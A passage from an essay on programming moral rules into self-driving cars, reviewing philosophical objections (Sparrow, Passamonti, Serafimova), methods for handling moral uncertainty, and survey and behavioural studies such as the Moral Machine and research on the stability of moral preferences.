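Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, a finite number can be very large. Twenty yes-or-no features of a road scene produce 1,048,576 combinations, and a short rule will cover them only if most of the features usually don't matter. Richard Holton's version of principles would also be hard for a computer to apply. He reads "lying is wrong" as "if an action is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one given the facts. A person can often tell when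 this condition is met, but a car can check only for the complications its designers listed or its training covered.

The encyclopedia distinguishes between standards, which are principles that explain why acts are right or wrong, and guides, which are principles that help people act well. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but is poor advice, while "have a diversified portfolio" is useful advice. For cars, this distinction matters more than whether particularists are right. "Five feet or wait" is a guide and doesn't explain what is wrong with passing a cyclist closely, so a particularist who thinks no principle explains it could still want cars to follow the rule.

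The same distinction should worry engineers, though, because guides "need not be algorithmic". People can apply a rough principle well by using judgement, so generalists could be right about moral principles without giving engineers any they can program.

Dancy thinks people can do without moral principles as guides, because we can rely on each other to do what is right in the circumstances, much as we rely on each other to behave sensibly without principles of rationality. The review of *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts Gerry, who is predictable because he accepts moral principles, with Patty, who is predictable because she assesses each case reliably. We may trust Patty after knowing her for years, but nobody has comparable grounds for trusting a new driving system. An inspector can at least check a written rule before the car has a driving record.

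### Calculation and moral estimation

Serafimova (2020) argues in *Whose morality?* that a machine could be good at knowing things without being a moral agent like a human being. She distinguishes calculation from moral estimation, roughly the difference between working out a result and judging what matters morally.

In the earlier example, the planner only calculates, by adding up the scores for squeezing past, crossing the line and staying behind. It does no estimation, which includes deciding that the cyclist's fear matters as well as her injuries, or that eight points of delay may be compared with six points of danger at all.

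One could reply that people did the estimating beforehand, when they chose the columns and weights. This is enough as long as the car meets situations like the ones they had in mind. But if the "cyclist" turns out to be a man pushing a bicycle with an injured child on the saddle, the weights may be badly wrong, and a person would re-estimate on the spot. Serafimova's distinction therefore explains well what the car lacks, but it doesn't show that the weights are wrong for ordinary traffic.

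### Whose dilemma it is

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) accepts that moral questions have right and wrong answers. But he argues, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, that a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it.

Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma. With heroic treatment, Zack will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists extremely accurately, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate compound interest, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about a noisy engine. He considers Brian and Charles sensible, since anyone competent could have worked out their answers for them. He considers Adam's thinking shallow,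 and argues that any remorse Adam later feels will be about his own decision, not the app's advice.

Sparrow also argues that the force of moral advice depends partly on who gives it. We listen to people whose lives show that they understand what is at stake and who "stand behind" their words. In his view, machines have no such lives, so they can't have moral authority, and he cannot see how they could feel remorse. He also denies that there is a body of ethical truths to train them on. If he is right, the Andersons' program, which learns from ethicists' verdicts, relies on a kind of expertise that doesn't exist.

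The app might still have given Adam the right answer. Sparrow would resist separating the answer from the thinking behind it, because he follows Gaita in holding that shallowness is itself a way of being wrong, not merely a cause of mistakes. This is persuasive about a son at his father's bedside, but less so about an engineer who sets a passing distance for thousands of strangers. We'd be alarmed if the right distance depended on her life history, and a cyclist given five feet of room is just as safe if the car can't feel remorse.

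Sparrow grants that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect, and that engineers can design machines to pursue set goals more or less well. But he concludes that people do all the ethics. Designers or users face the dilemmas and bear the responsibility, even for situations they didn't foresee. Where the stakes are high enough, he argues, this may be a strong reason not to use AI. A company that accepted his argument could still write moral rules for its cars, but it could not excuse a death by saying that the car had decided.

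### The halting problem

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) uses the halting problem from the mathematics of computing to try to prove a limit on moral machines.

Some programs finish, such as one that counts to ten, and others run for ever, such as one whose only instruction is "go back to the start". The theory Alan Turing founded in 1936 shows that no checker can correctly report, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

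The usual proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop begins by assuming that such a checker exists. It then uses the checker to build a program called Contrary. Given the text of any program, Contrary runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicted, which contradicts the assumption that the checker is always right.

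Passamonti applies this to machines that learn their moral principles from data and must check each new action against all their existing commitments. His example is a military drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. Civilians gather near an airbase it is on its way to bomb. The drone has to reconsider, but if its calculation never ends, it will carry on and strike without having decided to. A "Moral Checking Machine" that could always determine in advance whether the drone would reach a decision would have to solve the halting problem. Passamonti concludes that nobody can guarantee a decision in every case, and that an agent without this guarantee is not a moral agent.

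The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Turing proved that no single checker can determine whether every possible program will finish, but engineers can still prove that a particular program will, or write only programs for which they can prove it. Passamonti says that learned principles are inscrutable, so nobody can tell beforehand which decisions the machine will be able to compute. But people can know that a program will finish without knowing what it will decide. A standard feed-forward neural network does the same number of calculations for every input, so it always produces an output, even if nobody can explain it.

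Passamonti doesn't discuss planners with a fixed time limit, and the argument hardly applies to them. Suppose a car has a tenth of a second to choose a path, during which it travels about 1.4 metres at 50 kilometres an hour. It starts with a stored fallback, such as braking in its lane, scores as many other paths as it can, and takes the best it has found when the time runs out. Provided the timer works, the car always has a path to follow, even if the full search would never have ended.

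The time limit doesn't guarantee a good answer. With five manoeuvres available at each of ten steps, there are nearly 9.8 million possible sequences, and the car may have scored only a few thousand when time runs out. Choosing what it does then is also a moral decision. Passamonti's drone kills civilians because its designers made it carry on by default. If they had made it abort unless a fresh check approved the strike, the civilians would have survived even if the calculation never finished. Braking by default can also cause harm, since a lorry close behind may hit the car.

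Passamonti would say that a machine following its default hasn't made a moral decision. If so, its designers made the decision, as Sparrow would insist. Passamonti also assumes that a human operator would always decide, though people sometimes freeze. He leaves open how far his argument applies to machines with human-written principles, so it gives no clear reason to doubt a rule like "five feet or wait".

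### Acceptable conduct in a limited domain

Much of this argument concerns whether a machine could be moral in the way a good person is, and defenders of machine ethics can reply that a car only needs to behave acceptably in traffic. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defend machines that use explicit moral considerations in one area of activity, and they mostly set aside whether a machine could be conscious. They describe a car that is programmed to maximise happiness, so when a crash is inevitable it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number. They call its moral judgement simplistic and think that someone could probably build a crude version now, which is a separate question from whether anyone should.

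One reply to the objection that nobody can define ethics in computational terms is that nobody could fully explain how to play Go like an expert, yet computers learned to do it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the rules of Go determine who has won, while a car has no similar result to show whether it was right to make a passenger late for the sake of a cyclist's comfort.

Formosa and Ryan are responding to Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who would build machines to be safe rather than moral. A lift door needs a sensor that stops it closing on people, but nobody thinks it needs ethics. Formosa and Ryan agree about the lift door, but point out that safety can't settle a case in which one person's safety conflicts with another's. They use unavoidable crashes as their example, but a better one is a car crossing the double line to give a cyclist more room. This makes the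 cyclist safer and the passengers less safe, and it could happen on an ordinary drive.

The modest reply also needs people with different moral theories to agree on some conduct. *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* says the prospects for a machine that is a moral expert are good if something like utilitarianism is true, and poor if morality requires context-specific judgement and a rich range of emotions. It adds that programmers needn't wait for philosophers to settle which theory is right, because rival theories can support the same basic standards for different reasons. A utilitarian may want cars to leave cyclists room because it prevents injuries, a Kantian because cyclists should not be treated as mere obstacles, and a particularist because it is nearly always the right thing to do.

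This reply concedes that the rules don't express the whole of morality, and that the car neither understands them nor deserves credit for following them. It also concedes that the rules will sometimes give the wrong result and that the car often won't be able to tell. People must decide where the domain ends, and public roads are a much less tidy domain than a Go board. These concessions rule out a rule set that gives the right answer in every situation, but not rules that their authors can defend and correct, or cars that do better than present drivers.

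### Choosing when the right moral view is uncertain

Even within a limited domain, engineers may not know which moral view is correct. In 2017, Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim proposed that engineers treat this uncertainty somewhat like uncertainty about facts. A careful driver slows down if there might be a child behind a parked van, even if there probably isn't. Similarly, a car might avoid an act that is probably permissible if there is a fair chance that the act is seriously wrong.

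The method needs a credence for each moral view, meaning how likely the programmer thinks it is to be correct, and a score for each action on that view. The programmer multiplies each score by the credence, adds the results and chooses the action with the highest total:

expected value of an action = (credence in view 1 × its score on view 1) + (credence in view 2 × its score on view 2)

Suppose a car can wait behind a cyclist or pass narrowly:

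| Moral view | Credence | Wait | Pass narrowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| View 1: a small risk is worth the time saved | 0.7 | 0 | +2 |
| View 2: it is wrong to impose the risk on her | 0.3 | 0 | −10 |

Waiting has an expected value of 0. Passing has an expected value of (0.7 × 2) + (0.3 × −10) = 1.4 − 3 = −1.6. The car therefore waits, even though the programmer thinks view 1 is more likely to be right. A programmer who followed only the more likely view would let the car pass, ignoring how serious the wrong might be.

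Suppose passing scores −4 under view 2 instead of −10. The expected value becomes 1.4 − 1.2 = +0.2, so the car passes, even though the credences haven't changed and passing is still wrong under view 2.

It is hard to say which number is right. View 2 implies that passing is wrong, and perhaps that forcing the cyclist off the road would be twice as bad. Scores of −10 and −20 express that, but so do −4 and −8. View 2 doesn't determine how large its units are compared with view 1's, because view 1 measures risks against benefits and view 2 is about what people may do to each other. Multiplying view 2's original scores by any positive number k leaves its content unchanged, but the car passes if k is below about 0.47 and waits if k is above it. A programmer who picks k is therefore making a moral decision that neither view supports.

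One remedy is to rescale each view's scores so that its best and worst options differ by 1. With only waiting and passing available, passing then scores 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The car follows whichever view has the higher credence, so the method loses the sensitivity to serious wrongs that made it attractive.

The remedy also makes the answer depend on options nobody would choose. If the car could also force the cyclist off the road, that option might score −38 under view 1 and −20 under view 2. View 1's scores would then span 40 points and view 2's would span 20, so passing would score (0.7 × 2/40) − (0.3 × 10/20) = −0.115, and the car would wait. It would be strange if a narrow pass became wrong just because the car could also force the cyclist off the road.

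The method can still be useful. A programmer can try a range of values for k, and if the car waits under all the plausible ones, the problem of scale doesn't affect that decision. If the decision changes with k, as it does here, the people responsible should say openly how they are comparing the two views, because the arithmetic doesn't determine how to compare them.

The credences also need a source. In *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021), Andreia Martinho, Maarten Kroesen and Caspar Chorus implement decision-making under moral uncertainty with a latent class choice model, a statistical technique that groups people by their patterns of choice. According to TU Delft, they illustrate the approach by imagining an AI in charge of transport policy and asking whether its decisions would differ if it were uncertain about morality.

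The gap between "is" and "ought" also means that the size of a group does not determine how much credence its moral view deserves. For example, 70 per cent of people may accept narrow passes without there being a 70 per cent chance that such passes are acceptable.

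## Surveys of what people want the car to do

A survey can show a programmer how many people would object to a rule, but not how likely a moral view is to be true. Researchers have mostly asked people about collision dilemmas, so there is more evidence about what people want the car to do in rare crashes than about how much room they want it to leave a cyclist.

### Approving of a car and wanting to own it

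Joshua Greene's call for clear and consistent values was a response to six online surveys that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran between June and November 2015. They paid 1,928 people in the United States 25 cents each to take part. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints their paper with annotations.

In the first survey, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also placed the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. In the second survey, the researchers varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved until it approached the first survey's 76 per cent.

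Participants still rated the sacrifice as moral, on average, when they imagined a relative in the car with them, but they were much less keen to buy a car that would make it. On a scale of 1 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among different programs. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

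Participants didn't want a law requiring every car to minimise casualties. Their average agreement with legal enforcement was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, and their median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without such regulation to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues thought that opinion might shift, but later research has again found a preference for self-protective cars. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) cites a study by Liu and Liu in which people were more willing to use, and pay extra for, cars that protected their passengers.

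It isn't obvious what kind of inconsistency, if any, these people show. Someone can admire people who foster children without wanting to do it herself, and her two attitudes don't contradict each other. The participants' judgements weren't unstable, because they didn't give different answers to the same moral question. The surveys don't measure a gap between judgement and conduct either, since nobody bought a car, though they give good reason to expect one if both kinds of car went on sale. They do measure disagreement between participants, about a quarter of whom did not endorse the sacrifice even with ten lives against one.

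### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine website grew out of the same group's work. It shows visitors two pictures of a car that can't stop. The car stays on course in one and swerves in the other, and different characters die in each. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer.

A session of the Moral Machine contains 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other twelve are split evenly among six themes: humans against pets, larger groups against smaller ones, young against old, women against men, fit people against overweight people, and high social status against low. The dilemmas also vary in whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to save them. There are about 26 million possible combinations. When Edmond Awad and his colleagues published the results in *Nature* in October 2018, they had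 collected about 40 million decisions from 4 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Respondents most strongly preferred saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare pedestrians over passengers, and people crossing legally over jaywalkers.

The researchers grouped 130 countries into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. Visitors from the first cluster, which included North America and many European countries, were more inclined than others to let the car stay on course. Those from the second, a cluster of East Asian and Islamic countries, cared less about saving the young and more about saving people who obeyed the law. Those from the third, Latin American and French-influenced countries, had a stronger preference for saving women, the young, the fit and people of high status, and a weaker one for saving humans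 over pets. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly, and those from poorer countries were more forgiving of jaywalkers.

These differences are mostly of degree. For instance, the East Asian and Islamic cluster still preferred to spare the young, but less strongly than the other clusters did. Some later authors have mistakenly reported that it preferred to spare the old. An engineer could therefore find a fair amount of international agreement in the data, at least about sparing more people and sparing people over animals.

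Different patterns of individual choice can produce the same country average, though. If a country's visitors spare the younger character 70 per cent of the time, 70 per cent of them might always do so and the rest never, which would be disagreement. Or every visitor might do so in seven cases out of ten, which could reflect instability or a sensible response to other details in the pictures. Forty million decisions from 4 million people is an average of ten each, less than one full session, and with 26 million possible dilemmas hardly anyone would have met the same one twice. The visitors were also volunteers who had found the website and could read one of its ten languages, and a larger sample of such people would not be more typical of their countries.

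A more serious difficulty is that visitors had to choose one of the pictures. If someone thought a car should ignore age but leaned even slightly towards saving the child, the website recorded a preference for the young. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray replied to Awad's paper in *Nature* with studies that also let people say the car should treat the two sides equally. The great majority took that option, and wanted cars to ignore gender, age and status.

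People could sincerely hold both views, since "if one of them has to die, let it be the older one" is about one crash and "cars should not choose by age" is about a policy for all of them. However, the two results would lead to different software. A programmer who relied on the Moral Machine might add a term for age to the cost function, while one who relied on Bigman and Gray would not let the program use age at all. Bigman and Gray's question is closer to the programmer's, since she is writing a policy. But even if the car must treat people equally, she still has to decide whether it should, for example, brake in its lane, save the larger group or pick at random, and people may disagree about that too.

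### Whose place people imagine themselves in

Most surveys have asked people to answer as passengers or onlookers. In four experiments, Mayer and colleagues randomly assigned 1,390 people in Germany to imagine being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants saw pictures of a car that had to hit either the pedestrians or an obstacle, and hitting the obstacle would kill everyone inside. They had 15 seconds to choose. Two experiments had one passenger and one, two, five or ten pedestrians, while the other two reversed these numbers.

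People favoured whichever side they had been told to imagine themselves on. Participants in the pedestrian's place were consistently the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and those in the passenger's place were the least willing. The difference shrank in some experiments as the numbers became more unequal, but it never disappeared, even at ten lives against one.

Most participants in the place of a lone passenger said that the car should sacrifice them to save a group of pedestrians. Most of those in the place of a lone pedestrian likewise accepted their own death to save several passengers.

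Participants in the earlier experiments may just have wanted to look good, so Mayer and colleagues ran a fifth, in which 1,380 people imagined being a lone pedestrian in front of a car with five passengers. A third of them said directly whether the car should kill the passengers to save the pedestrian. The rest read a statement that it should, alongside another one such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, as opposed to both or neither, which hid their opinion about the car.

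The researchers didn't know anyone's birthday, so they couldn't work out what any individual thought. But they knew that about 15.8 per cent of Germans are born in those two months. If π is the share of people who want the car to save them and kill the five, and λ is the share who answer "both or neither", then

λ = 0.158π + 0.842(1 − π), so π = (0.842 − λ) / 0.684

If 56.8 per cent of people answered "both or neither", for example, π would be about 40 per cent. (Other participants saw a statement about being born between January and October, which let the researchers check that people had understood the instructions.)

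An estimated 40.1 per cent of people whose answers were hidden wanted the car to save them, compared with 41.0 per cent of those who answered directly. So there is no sign that people were pretending to be more selfless than they were, at least about an imaginary crash. About 60 per cent would have the car kill them to save five others, but the other 40 per cent would be hard for a manufacturer to dismiss.

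People also seem to limit self-protection in ways that selfishness alone wouldn't explain. In the virtual reality study *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019), people in a pedestrian's place preferred to endanger the car's occupants rather than themselves, but didn't show the same preference when the danger would fall on other pedestrians. Perhaps they thought that people who choose to travel by car should bear more of the risk.

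One experiment gives some support to the earlier suggestion that people should choose rules without knowing their own place in traffic. Mayer and colleagues describe a study by Huang and others in which participants first considered a dilemma without knowing which of the affected people they would be. These participants then gave more utilitarian answers to a later dilemma than a control group did. The experiment shows that the exercise changes people's answers, but not whether it improves them, and someone who rejects utilitarianism might say that it makes them worse.

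### Time to think, and where the passenger sits

In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) report seven studies with participants in the United States and Denmark, in which they varied the role people imagined themselves in and the time they had to decide. They began with a choice between killing one passenger and killing one pedestrian. Of the people given five seconds, 21.5 per cent chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 per cent of those given thirty seconds.

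In the third study they put a second passenger in the car. The table shows the percentage who chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with an otherwise identical study with a single passenger:

| Imagined role | One passenger, hurried | One passenger, unhurried | Two passengers, hurried | Two passengers, unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17.0 | 24.2 | 4.3 | 60.0 |
| Passenger | 22.0 | 41.3 | 28.8 | 50.0 |
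| Observer | 22.4 | 29.1 | 26.4 | 42.2 |

People who had to decide quickly mostly spared the pedestrian, regardless of how many people were at risk. Those given time to think paid more attention to the second passenger and split roughly evenly. Frank and colleagues interpret this to mean that people quickly apply a deontological rule against harming an innocent person in the street, but switch to utilitarian reasoning when they deliberate.

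Chance probably explains part of the jump from 4.3 to 60 per cent, because the two-passenger groups averaged fewer than 50 people each. The way participants were excluded from the first study also weakens the comparison. The software let people overrun the time limit, so the researchers dropped about a quarter of the participants: those in the hurried group who took too long, and those in the unhurried group who answered within seven seconds. The two groups therefore differed in the sort of people left in them as well as in the time they had. Still, the same pattern appeared in all four online studies that varied the time limit, and this flaw probably does not explain all of it.

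If the effect is real, the slower answers look like better guidance for a programmer, who has months to decide. But in the two-against-one case the slower answers split almost evenly, so deliberation increased disagreement.

Some other influences are harder to justify. When Frank and colleagues moved the passenger from the front seat to the back, the share of people in the passenger's role who chose to kill the pedestrian rose from 18.4 to 44.9 per cent. The car had no steering wheel, so the passenger had no control in either seat. The researchers suspect that people still held whoever sat in the "driver's" seat partly responsible. In another study, participants were slightly less willing to kill a pedestrian jaywalking at a red light than one using a crosswalk normally. This was the opposite of what the researchers had expected and of the Moral Machine's result. The effect only just passed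 the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it may not be real.

These experiments compare different groups of people, so the researchers did not observe anyone changing their mind. But the researchers assigned seats and roles at random, so the best explanation for the differences between groups is that many people would have answered differently in another group.

The results also conflict across surveys. Only 23 per cent of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants approved of killing one passenger to save one pedestrian, but a clear majority chose that in the experiments by Frank and colleagues, as did most of Mayer and colleagues' participants. Frank and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the car had to swerve to hit the pedestrian or to avoid her, so this apparently doesn't explain the conflict. The surveys also differed in their wording, their pictures and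 the people who took part, and any of these could be responsible. A company that based its rule for the one-against-one case on a single survey could have ended up favouring either the passenger or the pedestrian.

### Order effects among philosophers

In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order in which people read moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. They gave philosophers, other academics and members of the public pairs of cases in different orders, including versions of the trolley problem such as throwing a switch and pushing a man. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine of double effect, which says roughly that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

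In a further study in 2015, they encouraged some participants to stop and consider different versions of the case before answering. This didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or that they had held a stable opinion before the study, did no better.

This is a problem for the Andersons' proposal to derive a car's principles from the verdicts of ethicists. If the ethicists judge a case about pushing before a case about steering, the program may learn a different principle than if they had judged them in the reverse order. The designers can reduce the problem by shuffling the cases for each ethicist and discarding any verdict that depends on the order. They might then have few verdicts left about the cases they most wanted to settle. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman chose hard puzzles, and their results don't suggest that philosophers would waver over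 easy cases, such as whether a car may run someone over to save its passenger a minute.

### Asking the same people again

The direct way to measure instability is to ask the same person about the same case on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, but with kidney allocation rather than driving. Participants read about two patients who needed a transplant and chose which should get the only available kidney. They answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions came up in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

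The researchers defined response stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that match her most frequent answer:

response stability = (times she gave her most frequent answer) / (times she saw the case)

Someone who chooses the same patient 8 times out of 10 has a stability of 0.8, which is less impressive than it sounds. The lowest possible value is 0.5, because one of the two answers must be chosen at least half the time. Even someone who tossed a coin each time would average about 0.62 over ten showings, because ten tosses usually don't split evenly.

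People's answers were almost perfectly stable in easy cases. In the larger of the two studies, which analysed 52 people, average stability was at least 99 per cent for the three cases on which nearly everybody agreed and about 86 to 88 per cent for three disputed cases. Individual stability on the disputed cases ranged from 50 to 100 per cent, and only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any repeated case. The smaller study analysed 19 people and found somewhat higher stability in its harder cases, from about 90 to 95 per cent.

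Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the disputed cases, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Changes were most common when a person's other answers suggested that she found the two patients about equally deserving. The researchers estimated this with a model in which each fact about a patient, such as years on the waiting list, carries a weight, and the weights add up to a priority score:

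ln(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = A's score − B's score

If A's score is higher by 3, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 95 per cent of the time. If it is higher by 1, the figure is 73 per cent, and if the scores are equal, it is 50 per cent.

The close calls are also the cases where a programmer most needs answers. In the earlier example of learning from ethicists, the verdicts did not settle whether a car should overtake when that would add three points of danger for the cyclist. Only an answer about a case near the cut-off could settle it, and those answers are the least reliable.

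Boerstler and colleagues also trained a model on each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions. Models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73 to 75 per cent for models of different people.

That comparison probably exaggerates the problem. The models used to compare different people were each trained on all of a person's sessions, while those used to compare a person with themselves were each trained on only one session, and models trained on less data make more errors. When the researchers applied the same method to an imaginary participant who always followed a fixed rule, her models agreed with each other only 88 or 89 per cent of the time. Real people fell 20 points short of perfect agreement, and more than half of that gap may come from the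 method.

A larger study by some of the same researchers supports the main result. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) also asked which patient should get a kidney, and repeated six cases twice in each session. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three valid sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case, and did so less often when nearly all the facts favoured one patient. More than 1,400 people had started the study. Those who stayed may have been more conscientious than those who left, so the public's answers could be less stable than these figures suggest.

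Neither study shows how stable people's views about cars are, and Boerstler and colleagues say that the results could be very different for autonomous vehicles. The closest evidence they cite is a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who repeated trolley-style dilemmas and found that 8 to 20 per cent of participants changed their answer about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others. Adding a car to the dilemma probably wouldn't make people's answers much more stable, but this should be tested.

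### How much instability matters to a count

Suppose a survey asks 100 people about a rule for cars that 53 of them usually favour and 47 usually oppose. Each person has a 14 per cent chance of giving the opposite of their usual answer, independently of the others. The expected number in favour is (53 × 0.86) + (47 × 0.14), or about 52. The total typically varies by three or four either way, so roughly one survey in five of the same 100 people would produce a majority against the rule.

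With 10,000 people split in the same proportions, the expected total is about 5,216 in favour, and chance typically moves it by only about 35 votes. The majority would practically never flip. Random instability is therefore a serious problem for a car that tries to follow its owner's personal values, and for a small panel of ethicists, but not for a large national survey that only wants to know which side is ahead. (How to combine people's answers fairly is another matter.)

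Seats, roles and order push many people's answers in the same direction, so even a million responses won't correct for the effect of the seat if every respondent sees the passenger in the front. At best, researchers can vary such details deliberately and check whether the majority preference holds. In Mayer and colleagues' experiments, the preference for saving a much larger group held when roles changed, so it is better evidence of what people want than any preference found with only one survey format.

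### Noise, reflection and the right answer

When someone's answer changes, a researcher who sees only the choices can't tell why. Many participants in the 2025 kidney study relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that the participants might have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or might have worked out what they cared about. A programmer should prefer the earlier answers in the first case and the later ones in the second.

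High response stability is useful to a programmer because it means that a person's recorded answer is likely to be the one they would give tomorrow, but it doesn't mean that they have good reasons for it. Someone who always clicks on the same answer without thinking would get a perfect score. Judith Jarvis Thomson changed her mind about the trolley problem after many years of careful thought, and that would lower her score.

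Mistaking a real change in someone's values for noise, or noise for a real change, causes practical problems. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated surveys that choose each question based on a person's earlier answers, which normally saves time. When the simulated person's values changed drastically partway through and there were many facts to consider, this method did no better than asking questions at random, and sometimes did worse, because it kept relying on answers that no longer reflected her values.

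Surveys could be improved by asking people for their reasons. If someone now wants the car to wait behind the cyclist because she has learned how often close passes cause falls, her view has probably improved. A changed answer is probably not an improvement when the person can't remember answering differently last week. People can make up reasons after the fact, so this won't always work, but it's more informative than only asking them to choose again.

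Even a stable, well-reasoned answer may be mistaken, and no survey can rule that out without some other way of knowing what is right. The survey may also have asked the wrong question. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios left out uncertainty, and ask whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcyclist, given that its passenger is more likely to survive the crash than the rider is. Someone who always says that a car should save ten people rather than one has not said how much extra risk its passenger should bear to protect the rider.

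## Experiments comparing what people say with what they do

Because people don't have to act on their survey answers, psychologists have measured the gap between moral judgement and conduct by putting people in situations where they must act, or seem to act, and comparing their behaviour with what people say about the same situations. Most of these experiments question one group and observe another, since someone who has just stated a principle may feel bound to follow it. They can therefore show that the two groups differ, but not that any particular person acts against their own stated principles.

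### Paying to stop a stranger's pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and let them spend it on sparing a stranger electric shocks. There were 20 rounds. Paying £1 in a round cancelled the shock, paying less weakened it, and paying nothing delivered the strongest one. Participants met the stranger, felt a mild sample shock themselves, and watched the stranger's hand react on video after each choice. At the end, a random draw multiplied whatever they had left by up to ten. (The stranger was working for the researchers, and the video was an old recording of real shocks.)

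Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said they would keep £1.53 on average. The people with real money kept an average of £12.52, and every one of them kept something. The researchers had also described the experiment to 88 others, and 74 per cent of them predicted that people would keep less when the shocks were real.

Participants who suspected a trick would have had little reason to pay, but the researchers had already excluded four doubters, and the 15 people who believed most firmly in the shocks still kept £11.75 on average. A bigger problem is that the written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to protect the stranger or keep it, whereas people in the real experiment could compromise in every round. The average and spread reported for the written version fit two people keeping all £20 and the other 24 keeping nothing.

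In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues tried three more imaginary versions. The first was a longer written description. In the next, people worked through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the last, they also met the stranger and felt the sample shock. The amount people kept rose with each version. In the last, which had 15 participants, it was practically the same as in the real experiment, even though the money and the shocks were still imaginary.

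So the large gap was mainly between responses to a thin description and responses to a detailed one, and more detailed surveys might predict conduct quite well. But a programmer has to decide whether she wants to predict conduct. These participants said what they would do, not what they thought was right, and someone can keep the money while thinking it shameful. For guidance on how a car should treat cyclists, she may do better to ask people who don't feel the temptation.

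### Harming one to spare five

*The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) describes an experiment in which greed can't explain the gap between what people say and what they do, because the people making the choice had nothing to gain. The researchers turned the trolley problem into a quiz with 202 participants at the University of Leicester. After six players had each won £10, the experimenter threatened to take the money from five of them. Some of the other participants, both players and audience members, could press a button to save the five players' money, but the sixth player would then lose his or her £10. One randomly chosen decision took effect.

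About 78 per cent of the 58 people who had a button pressed it, but only 57 per cent of the observers who took a side said that the person should press it. Gold and colleagues suggest that many people may have pressed the button despite thinking they ought not to, or that having the power to decide may have changed their view of what they ought to do. The researchers had not asked the people with buttons what they ought to do, because they expected self-justifying answers.

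They asked everyone to rate how right or wrong it was to press the button, on a scale from 1 to 9. People who had a button gave an average answer of 4.22, slightly towards "wrong". Even if everyone who refrained had answered 1, those who pressed would have averaged at most about 5.15, so some of them must have pressed it without thinking it was right. This is one of the few signs that the same people's judgements and conduct differ, though only £10 per person was at stake.

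People's judgements also differed between the hypothetical case and the real one. People who only read about a £10 quiz were more likely to think that an audience member should press the button than that a player should, while observers of the real quiz were more likely to think that a player should. Both differences were close to the threshold of statistical significance, so either could be due to chance.

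Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, used animals and a more serious harm. As Bialek (2019) explains in a commentary, 208 participants first answered ordinary trolley problems, then decided whether to give one mouse an electric shock to spare five others the same shock. Some made this choice about imaginary mice, and others about real mice, without knowing that the shock was fake. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* reports that people were twice as likely to refrain from shocking the single mouse when the choice was imaginary. Their answers to the trolley problems didn't predict what they did to the real mice, but did predict some of what they felt and thought while deciding.

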